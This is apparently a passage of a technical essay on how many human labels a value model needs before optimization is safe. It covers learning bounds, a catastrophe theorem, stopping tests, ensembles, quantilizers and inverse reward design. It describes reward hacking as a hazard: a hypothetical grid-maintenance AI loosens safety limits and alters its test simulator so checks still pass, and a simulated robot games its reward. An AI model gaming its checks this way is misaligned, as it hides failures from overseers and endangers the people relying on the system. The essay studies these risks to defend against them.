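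If the bad stretch covers 10% of the line, ten evenly spaced queries are enough to find it. Binary search then locates each end to within 0.1% of the line with about seven more labels per end, for a total of about 24. When bad futures are much rarer, most of the labels go to finding the first one.

Dasgupta also showed that a different kind of query can help. In one of his examples, the pool includes a few futures of a rare kind, whose values depend on the same unknown weights as those of the common kind. The rival value functions differ only slightly on the common futures but split evenly on the rare ones, so a few labels on the rare ones make it easy to find the small region among the common futures. The unusual case in the trolley problem plays the same role. But if only one in a billion of the generator's futures is useful, a program may have to produce about a billion to find one.

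His general measure, the splitting index, is the fraction of the remaining disagreements between rival value functions that a good query is sure to eliminate. When the index is 1/2, the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the precision, as in binary search. When it is as small as ε, active learning has no advantage over labeling randomly chosen queries.

Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman argue that such lower bounds need careful interpretation, because active learning helps in the limit, often exponentially. In the line example, finding a bad stretch of fixed size takes a fixed number of labels, and further precision then takes few more. A model that predicts no bad stretch may also be right from the start. But the project needs to confirm this before running an optimizer against the model, and it can't do so without checking every place where a bad stretch might be.

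### The alignment dimension

A project that only needs to pick a good future from a list may not need to learn the whole value function. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) gives the exact conditions under which this easier task is possible. In its model, each answer to a question is either good or bad, and the base model produces a good answer with probability at least γ. A program is given labeled answers to some questions, then has to choose a good answer from k new answers to another question.

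Their measure, the alignment dimension, is the largest number of pairs of answers that can have independent winners. For example, there are eight ways to choose one winner from each of three pairs. If the set of candidate value functions includes, for each of the eight, a function that accepts all three winners and rejects all three losers, the alignment dimension is at least three.

Hanneke and colleagues proved that a set of value functions is learnable in this sense if and only if its alignment dimension is finite. If any pattern of good and bad is possible over infinitely many futures, the dimension is infinite, and no finite number of labels can guarantee success. If raters accept a future when a weighted sum of its d features passes some cutoff, the dimension is at most d.

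Their method learns to tell which of two answers is good and then holds a tournament among the k candidates. If the comparisons are correct, each good answer beats every bad one, so an answer with the most wins must be good. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of training examples it needs is:

(k²/ε) × (alignment dimension + log(1/δ))

Here ε is the tolerated rate of bad choices and δ is the chance that training fails. Suppose a tenth of the base model's answers are good, the alignment dimension is 10, and both ε and δ are 5%. The program then needs about 360,000 training examples and 37 candidate answers per question, so that at least one is likely to be good.

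In some cases the program needs no labels at all, even though learning the value function would be impossible. Suppose every question has one answer that all the candidate value functions rate as good and another on which they disagree. The program can choose the first whenever it appears. If only the second appears, it must be good, since at least one available answer always is. A value model that fits all its labels could still rate a bad second answer to a new question as good, and an optimizer relying on that model might choose it. Choosing futures that every plausible value system accepts could therefore require far fewer labels than finding out which system is right. But Hanneke and colleagues also give an example in which no answer is acceptable to all the remaining value functions, so this strategy fails, although the tournament still works.

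This theorem gives much less protection against an optimizer than it may seem to. The candidates at test time have to come from the same base model as the training data, so the guarantee no longer applies if reinforcement learning changes the model or someone replaces it with a better generator. The number of examples needed also grows with k², so comparing a million candidates instead of 37 would take about 730 million times as many. And because answers are counted only as good or bad, the 5% of choices that go wrong could include a catastrophe.

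### How labels limit the gain from optimization

Aouad and colleagues combined the number of labels and the optimization pressure in one formula. They assume that the true values of possible futures are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each question makes a random fraction p of the futures available. A project buys M comparisons, choosing the pairs in advance, and an optimizer then selects an available future, with a KL divergence from the base model of at most K. The average gain in true value over the base model can't exceed:

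σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The part with M comes from counting the futures that raters have seen. M comparisons involve at most 2M futures, of which about 2pM are available for a given question. The labels contain no information about any other future, so choosing an unlabeled one gives an average gain of zero. Let Z be the amount by which the best labeled and available future exceeds the overall average value, or 0 if none exceeds it. The average gain can't be larger than the average of Z.

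To bound Z, take any positive number t. For a single draw X from the bell curve, the average of e^(tX) is e^(t²σ²/2). Adding this up over the labeled and available futures gives:

average of e^(tZ) ≤ (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2)

Since e^(t × average of Z) is never larger than the average of e^(tZ), taking logarithms and dividing by t gives:

gain ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2 ln(1 + 2pM))/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). A similar argument, with K in place of the logarithm, gives the earlier limit, σ√(2K).

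With p at 0.01, the limits are:

| Comparisons | Largest possible gain | KL at which labels become the limit | Best-of-N search with that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 3.3σ | 5.3 | about 550 candidates |
| 10⁶ | 4.5σ | 9.9 | about 54,000 |
| 10⁸ | 5.4σ | 14.5 | about 5.4 million |

Each hundredfold increase in labels adds only about one standard deviation. A gain of 10σ would take at least 2.6 × 10²³ comparisons. Optimizing beyond the KL in the third column can't raise the limit, and it may do harm if the value model has exploitable errors. By this formula, a project would need about 37 billion comparisons before the number of labels stopped limiting a search of two billion random candidates, which is the number of possible sets of policies in the study by Barnett and colleagues.

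Aouad and colleagues also showed that a project can come fairly close to this limit by choosing a small group of futures and comparing every pair in it. A million comparisons are enough to rank 1,414 futures this way. About 14 of them would be available for a given question, and the best of 14 is typically 1.7σ above average. Active learning, in which a program chooses each comparison in light of earlier answers, would help a lot here. If labels are always correct, it can sort about 63,000 futures with the same budget. About 630 of them would be available for a given question, and the best of 630 is typically about 3.1σ above average. The theorem covers only pairs chosen in advance, and Aouad and colleagues leave active learning for future work.

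Their repeat of Gao and colleagues' experiment used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, all labeled by a larger model. The value models had 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. Each one then searched up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average true value it reached at any search size. For the smallest model, this table shows how much of the variation in that peak each formula explained:

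| Peak grows in proportion to | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The data clearly rule out rapid growth but barely distinguish the first two formulas. With noisy labels, log M fit the smallest model slightly better. For the two larger models with noiseless labels, √(log M) fit significantly better than the alternatives.

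The main reason to doubt the exact numbers is the assumption of independent values, under which a label on one future provides no information about any unlabeled one. Real value models generalize. The models in the experiments generalized to new test prompts, and their gains still grew slowly. But the researchers fitted the height and steepness of each curve to the data, so the good fit supports the formula's shape but not the limits in the first table.

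### A theorem about catastrophe

The formula from Aouad and colleagues gives a limit on how much good an optimizer can do. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked how much information a value model must contain to prevent a very capable optimizer from doing serious harm.

They compare the optimizer with two baselines. The first is a system that knows nothing about the world or human values, so it leaves things about as good as they are now. A robot with an untrained neural network, for example, would probably fall over. The second is a highly capable system that pursues a goal unrelated to human values and may rearrange the world into something people would find worthless. A catastrophe is an average result below some safety threshold between the two baselines.

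The theorem requires three conditions:

- The optimizer knows how the world works and fully maximizes a value model that was complete before anyone knew which outcomes would be attainable.
- The true values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution.
- Which outcomes are attainable is unrelated to how good they are.

To stay above the safety threshold, the value model must then contain at least this much information about true values:

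(1 / attainability) × KL(threshold, baseline)

Attainability is the probability that a capable system would produce an outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome makes that probability highest. The baseline is slightly above the average result of pursuing an unrelated goal. The KL term treats the threshold and the baseline as the probabilities of heads for two coins and measures how different the coins are. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the KL term is about 2.3 bits. If attainability is at most one in a billion, the value model needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A comparison provides at most one bit, so raters would have to make at least 2.3 billion comparisons if labels were the only source of those bits.

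Marklund and colleagues explain the first factor with a simple case in which there are a billion groups of outcomes and only one will turn out to be attainable. The value model has to be ready before anyone knows which. For the optimizer to do well, the outcome the model rates highest in whichever group is attainable must usually be good. Since values are independent, information about one group doesn't help with the others, so the model needs separate information about each.

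Their practical example is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its value model counts outages and checks whether the software passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. Engineers could correct this flaw in the value model once they knew about it, but there are too many possible flaws to list in advance.

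A full record of what happens to such a system might take up terabytes, and Marklund and colleagues suggest that the value model would need to cover millions or billions of alternative records. The total would then be at least a million terabytes, or 8 × 10¹⁸ bits, which is far more than raters could ever supply through comparisons. This is a rough illustration, and nobody has measured the size of a record or the number of records needed for a real system.

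A small amount of human feedback may still be useful despite the theorem. Marklund and colleagues also proved that, under a mild condition, a value model with very little information can improve on the first baseline if the optimization is weak enough.

### Why human values may need fewer labels

The most questionable condition is that values are independent, because it makes human values as hard to describe as random noise. If the true value function were a sum of 1,000 features, with each weight specified to 20 bits, it would fit in 20,000 bits, and no value model could contain more information about it than that. Whatever raters' judgments depend on must also fit inside human brains. A brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, which at a few bits each would hold tens of terabytes, not billions of terabytes.

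Marklund and colleagues consider a limited form of this objection. They divide outcomes into cells and assume that all outcomes in a cell have the same value and that values in different cells are independent. The theorem still holds, but with the attainability of whole cells instead of single outcomes. They argue that this may not help, because similar outcomes may be either all attainable or all unattainable.

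That argument seems weak for broad categories. Suppose a cell contains 1,000 versions of a peaceful democracy, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of being attainable. If these chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one version is attainable, and the first factor falls from 1,000 to about 1.6. If either all 1,000 versions are attainable or none are, the factor stays at 1,000. For societies, these chances are probably partly correlated, and the amount of information required depends heavily on how strong the correlation is.

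Even if human values have a short description, finding it may take many labels. In a version of Dasgupta's example with a million possible places for the bad stretch, 20 bits are enough to specify the right one. But finding it by asking about one future at a time can take nearly a million labels, because almost every answer is "acceptable" and provides almost no information. So a short description makes the task feasible only if the project can also find queries that divide the remaining possibilities fairly evenly.

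Pretrained language models may already contain much of the necessary information. The theorem limits the total information in the value model, whatever its source, and these models have learned what people want and fear from trillions of words. Labels would have to supply only what is missing. In the experiment with doctors' notes, eight well-chosen labels in each round were enough to correct the scoring rules. But doctors' notes are a familiar kind of text, and people have written much less about the futures that an optimizer might invent. Language models also learn human biases from what people write.

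The theorem also covers only objectives that judge outcomes. It doesn't cover systems that learn to imitate human actions or that must follow rules about how they act. These systems may be safer, but Marklund and colleagues note that judging outcomes is what allows an AI to find solutions people don't know, such as a cure for cancer.

The value model in the theorem never changes, but Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI could keep learning what people want, for example by asking them about outcomes it is uncertain about. In the case with a billion groups, developers who waited until they knew which group was attainable would need only a few bits of information about that group, instead of 2.3 billion bits. This is the strongest reason for labeling the futures that an optimizer is about to choose instead of trying to cover everything in advance. This approach works only if raters see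 those futures before the system acts and can recognize what is wrong with them.

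## When to stop asking, and what to do about futures left unjudged

Raters can't judge every possible future, so developers eventually have to stop asking them and let an optimizer use the value model. The developers need a test for when that is reasonably safe and a rule for how the optimizer should treat futures that raters haven't judged.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a team draws 3,000 futures at random from a generator, and raters find none that the value model badly overrates. If such futures make up a share p of the generator's output, the chance of drawing none of them is (1 − p)^3000. The team can be 95% confident that p is below the value that makes this chance 5%:

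3,000 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the 95% upper limit is about 3/n when none of n results is bad. One bad future among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 4.7/3,000, or 0.16%.

The team can't count labels it has already used for training, and it can't keep drawing new samples until one contains no bad futures. If the true rate of bad futures stays at 0.1%, each sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance of containing none, so the chance that at least one of 20 samples contains none is about 64%. If raters notice only half of the bad futures, the upper limit on the true rate doubles to 0.2%.

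Even a valid result gives little protection against search. If 0.1% of futures are badly overrated, an optimizer that examines 10,000 candidates will encounter about ten of them, and it will pick one if it outscores the good candidates. To keep the chance of encountering even one below 5%, the rate would have to be under 5 in a million, and showing that takes about 600,000 clean labels. In general, the team needs about 60 clean labels per candidate examined. For the two billion sets of policies in Barnett and colleagues' study, that is 120 billion labels.

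Testing only what the optimizer finally chooses takes far fewer labels. The team can run 3,000 separate searches of 10,000 candidates each, or 30 million candidates in all, and have raters judge only the 3,000 winners. If all the winners are sound, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such searches end badly. This result holds only for the same generator and the same amount of search, and one failure in 1,000 may be far too many if the winner is a plan for a whole country.

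### Estimating what the sample missed

When raters do find errors, the pattern of errors gives some indication of how many remain. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a way to estimate this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War:

chance that the next future shows a new kind of error ≈ kinds seen exactly once / futures sampled

Suppose the 3,000 futures contain ten kinds of error. Six kinds appear once, three appear twice and one appears three times. The chance that the next future shows a new kind is about 6/3,000, or 0.2%. So even if the team corrected all ten known kinds, the value model would still go wrong in some new way on about one future in 500. A related formula predicts how many new kinds another 3,000 futures would reveal. It starts with the number of kinds seen once, subtracts the number seen twice, adds the number seen three times, and so on, which here gives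 6 − 3 + 1 = 4.

The estimate depends on how finely the team sorts errors into kinds, and it can miss rare kinds. Suppose there are 1,000 further kinds of error, each with a probability of one in ten million. A sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing none of them, but a search of ten million candidates would turn up about 1,000 such errors.

### Forecasting from the worst cases so far

Near misses contain information that a count of failures leaves out. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used them to predict how a chatbot that passes a small test will behave on many more requests. For each test request, they measured p, the probability of a harmful answer, which may be tiny but is rarely zero. They then fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities. On the scale they used, a straight line means that −ln p for the worst request shrinks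 by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

The table uses invented numbers in which that factor is two thirds. The team measures the first two rows and forecasts the others.

| Requests | −ln p for the worst request | Chance of a harmful answer to it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

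In the main experiments, a language model wrote requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

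A team could extrapolate the size of its value model's ten worst overratings in a similar way, although nobody appears to have tried it. Raters disagree so much about stories about society that the ten largest apparent errors might be mostly noise, so the team would first need many more ratings of those ten futures.

The bigger problem is that Jones and colleagues assume later requests come from the same source as the test requests, and that nobody tailors requests to the chatbot. An optimizer violates both assumptions. The researchers point out that searching directly for failures has the opposite weakness, since it can turn up cases too rare to matter in practice. But the rarity of a failure gives a value model little protection against an optimizer.

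### A practical stopping test

Each of these checks can miss errors that another would catch, so a project should combine several. It could require all of the following before it stops asking, with thresholds set in advance. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody seems to have tested this combination on futures of societies.

| Check | Result needed to stop | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
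| Raters judge the winners of 3,000 searches | None badly overrated | Failures in fewer than 1 in 1,000 searches |
| An outside team searches for overrated futures | Few found, nearly all of known kinds | Flaws that both teams' methods miss |
| The team retrains without labels from one region and tests the model there | Little overrating, or clear ensemble disagreement wherever there is a lot | Regions unlike any that raters have judged |

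The outside team should not include anyone who chose the training queries, because a value model will usually do well against the search used in its training. KataGo beat every opponent it had trained against and then lost most of its games to a new one. The team also needs at least as much computing power as the later optimizer will have.

Comparing the two teams' findings gives an estimate of how many flaws neither has found. Ecologists do the same with animals, by marking those they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch:

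total number of kinds ≈ kinds found by team A × kinds found by team B / kinds found by both

Suppose each team searches the same version of the model and finds 100 kinds of overrated future. If five kinds are on both lists, the estimated total is 2,000, of which the teams have found 195. If 99 are on both lists, the estimate is 101. But a large overlap can also mean that the teams searched in the same way, for example with similar language models, so it is a weaker reason to stop than a small overlap is to continue.

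To check held-out regions, the team might remove every label on societies without elections, retrain the value model, and see how it scores those societies. Repeating this for other regions shows how the model behaves where it has no labels, and whether the ensemble disagrees where the model is wrong. If the ensemble members agree on a badly wrong score, the team shouldn't rely on disagreement to detect errors in the scores of other unjudged futures.

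### Scoring uncertain futures low

Once labeling stops, the optimizer can treat disagreement as a reason for caution. One common formula is:

cautious score = average of the ensemble's scores − their standard deviation

Here is how it would rank three futures, using invented scores from five value models:

| Future | Scores | Average | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prosperous democracy | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 3.4 |
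| A society without money | 0, 2, 5, 8, 10 | 5 | 1.3 |
| A society of puppets that act happy | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 |

The formula moves the society without money from second place to last, which is sensible if nobody has judged anything like it. It does nothing about the puppets, because all five models make the same mistake.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found both effects in chatbots and text summarizers. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then trained five value models from each. The 25 value models were almost equally accurate on ordinary answers. But on two of the three tasks, two value models with different pretraining chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

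Ensembles of five value models reduced overoptimization, and they worked better when their members differed in pretraining than when they differed only in the later training on labels. A larger value model and a language model judged the results. The ensembles didn't eliminate the problem, because all members shared some errors. Summaries became too short when the researchers optimized for factual accuracy and too long when they optimized for quality, and chatbots overused stock formats.

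Later work has had similar trouble. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on grade-school math, using the combined judgment of several models as its score. Late in training, that score kept rising while accuracy fell, as had also happened with a single evaluator.

An ensemble of five also takes about five times as much compute to train and run as a single model. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less, such as one network with several output layers, but members that share most of a network may also make more of the same mistakes. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so one member may score every answer to a question five points higher than another for no reason. Eisenstein and colleagues had to train all the members to keep their scores centered near zero before the disagreement between them was meaningful.

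### Limiting the search

A project can also leave the scores alone and search less. Marklund and colleagues' result on weak optimization suggests that this can be both safe and useful, but the right limit is hard to find in practice. The project could increase optimization pressure in steps, have raters judge a sample of the output at each step, and return to an earlier step when the ratings stop rising. This would catch the kind of decline in average value that Gao and colleagues measured, but it would usually miss a rare disaster. If one output in 1,000 is disastrous, raters who judge 100 outputs at a step have a 90% chance of seeing none. Stopping early also gives up any further improvement that a harder search would have found.

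Most chatbot training limits the search with a KL penalty, which Eisenstein and colleagues found works well alongside an ensemble. But KL divergence is an average over all outputs, so it can stay small even when a few futures become much more likely. In an earlier example, a divergence of 0.1 let one future become about 22,000 times as likely.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a method that limits the increase for every option. Her quantilizer ranks the base model's output by score and picks at random from the top share q, such as the top 10%. No option can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base model. To get the average cost, we multiply each option's cost by its probability and add up the results. As long as no cost is negative, this means that:

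quantilizer's average cost ≤ base model's average cost / q

Suppose the base model generates a disastrous policy once in a million tries. A 10% quantilizer would choose that policy at most once in 100,000 tries, however high the policy scores, while an optimizer that always takes the top score could choose it every time. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds that quantilizing is the best possible method among those with the same limit on harm.

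The choice of q matters a great deal. The table shows results for quantilizers applied to a very long list with the same mix of options as the earlier 1,000-option example, where 1% of the options are unlike anything raters have judged.

| Picks from | Share of picks that are uncovered | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 4% | 1.5 |
| Top 1% | 30% | 1.8 |
| Top 0.1% | Nearly 100% | 0.3 |

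Experiments have given mixed results. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of human players as the base. In one task, a hopping robot got points for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel without falling. The full optimizer leaned and fell over. Quantilizers beat the full optimizer on all three tasks but did somewhat worse than plain imitation of the human players on two.

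The guarantee also depends on the base model being fairly safe, and it weakens when a system makes many choices. Suppose a harmful plan takes six steps and the base model takes each step one time in ten, so it completes the plan once in a million tries. If each step scores higher than the alternatives at that point, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% at every step completes the plan every time. Applying the method once to whole plans avoids this, but then the base model has to produce good plans often enough for the top 10% to be useful.

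### Keeping the objective in its original setting

Disagreement within an ensemble depends partly on accidents of training. Inverse reward design instead identifies the objectives that would have fitted the original situations equally well. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and would rather it took dirt paths than crossed grass. She never imagined lava, so her scoring rule doesn't cover it, and a robot that follows the rule literally may drive straight through it.

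The method treats the rule as evidence about what she wants:

P(stated rule | true values) ∝ e^(β × true value of the behavior the rule produces in the original setting)

Here β indicates how good the designer is at writing rules. The original setting had no lava, so whether she truly dislikes lava or likes it, her rule would be explained equally well. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava and chooses the route that does best under the worst of the plausible values.

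The same reasoning could apply to a value model. Suppose raters have judged only countries that people are free to leave. The model gives two points per unit of prosperity, but the labels contain no evidence about closed borders, which might be worth −10, 0 or +10 points.

| Country | If −10 | If 0 | If +10 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperity 4, open borders | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Prosperity 5, closed borders | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

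A model that gives closed borders a weight of 0 would score the closed country above the open one, 10 to 8, but planning for the worst case leads to choosing the open one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Their robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the stated rule literally, even when it had no lava detector and its only input was 50 raw measurements for each square. Both robots did worse when a program first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The program sometimes labeled lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. For the other robot, the sorting made the true values harder to infer, because the stated rule was no longer a weighted sum of the raw measurements.

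The calculation takes a lot of computation because it requires working out how a robot would behave under many possible rules. The tests used only weighted sums of features, and the method can't work well if none of the candidate rules is close to the true values. The worst case also depends on the choice of baseline, because scores have no natural zero. If the baseline is the robot's starting position, the robot tends to stay there whenever it is very unsure. In early tests, typical behavior in training worked best as the baseline.

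### Asking a person during use

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to correcting a faulty objective. In 2020, Shah and colleagues argued for systems that mix acting with asking, instead of learning all of a person's preferences before acting. Such a system needs to ask only about preferences that affect its current task, and it has a reason to keep options open until it gets an answer. For example, a planner unsure whether people value a forest would leave the forest standing while it asks.

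*AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that ordinary chatbot training, which rewards highly rated single answers, discourages a chatbot from asking what the user meant.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves that asking can work even when some mistakes are permanent. When the system's current situation is far from those it has already asked about, it asks a mentor, who demonstrates what to do. Over time its average performance approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks falls toward zero.

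Some outside help of this kind is necessary. In an example called "Heaven or Hell," one action leads to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever, and nothing in the system's experience indicates which is which. Trying an action to find out could be disastrous, but the system could miss the high rewards if it never tries either.

The guarantee becomes very weak when situations vary in many ways. After T steps in n dimensions, the limit on the average loss per step shrinks in proportion to:

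T^(−1/(2n + 2))

Cutting this limit to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps in one dimension and 10²² times as many in ten dimensions. The method also needs a measure of distance under which similar situations call for similar actions, but a small change in a description can reverse the right answer, as in the story that adds "nobody is allowed to leave."

For social futures, raters can judge a shortlist before anyone acts on it. Rating 100 futures 36 times each would take 3,600 ratings, far fewer than covering the whole space. But the system can only become about as good as the people it learns from, and none of them has lived in a society of digital minds. Raters may also approve a siren world, which looks good but is actually bad, and waiting for their answer can be harmful in an emergency.

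### Good futures that caution rules out

Each of these methods can reject a future because it is unfamiliar, even if it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids unknown terrain because it might be lava will also avoid "a giant pot of gold." If the example of the two countries involved a cure for aging that raters had never considered, instead of closed borders, and the cure's weight might be −10, 0 or +10, the worst-case rule would reject the country with the cure for the same reason.

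Quantilizers have this problem in a different form. Their guarantee assumes that an option's true value may be far below its score but not far above it. *When to use quantilization* points out that the method is therefore suitable only if it doesn't make enormous unseen benefits less common. If both unseen harms and unseen benefits could be unlimited, only imitating the base model comes with any guarantee. Imitation limits the harm but gives up the benefits of optimization.

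How much we lose by ignoring unfamiliar futures depends on how good they could be. In the 1,000-option example, the best of the ten uncovered options typically has a true value of about 1.5, while the best-scoring covered option is worth about 2.9, so ignoring all ten loses almost nothing. If the true values of those ten options had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the best would typically be worth about 15 and the worst about −15. Trusting their scores would then be reckless, but ignoring the options would usually mean giving up about 12 points, and ten accurate labels would be enough to find the best one.

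A low cautious score is a good reason to delay choosing a future, but not to discard it. A project could keep a list of futures with a high average score but a low cautious score, and reserve part of each year's query budget for them. The society without money would be near the top of that list.

When raters can't judge a future from a description, their labels can't establish whether it is good. A small, reversible trial may help, such as trying a new institution in one town before a whole country adopts it. Some changes can't be tried that way, and waiting isn't always safe. Several of these methods treat present conditions or past human behavior as the safe choice, which is a mistake if the present course leads to disaster.
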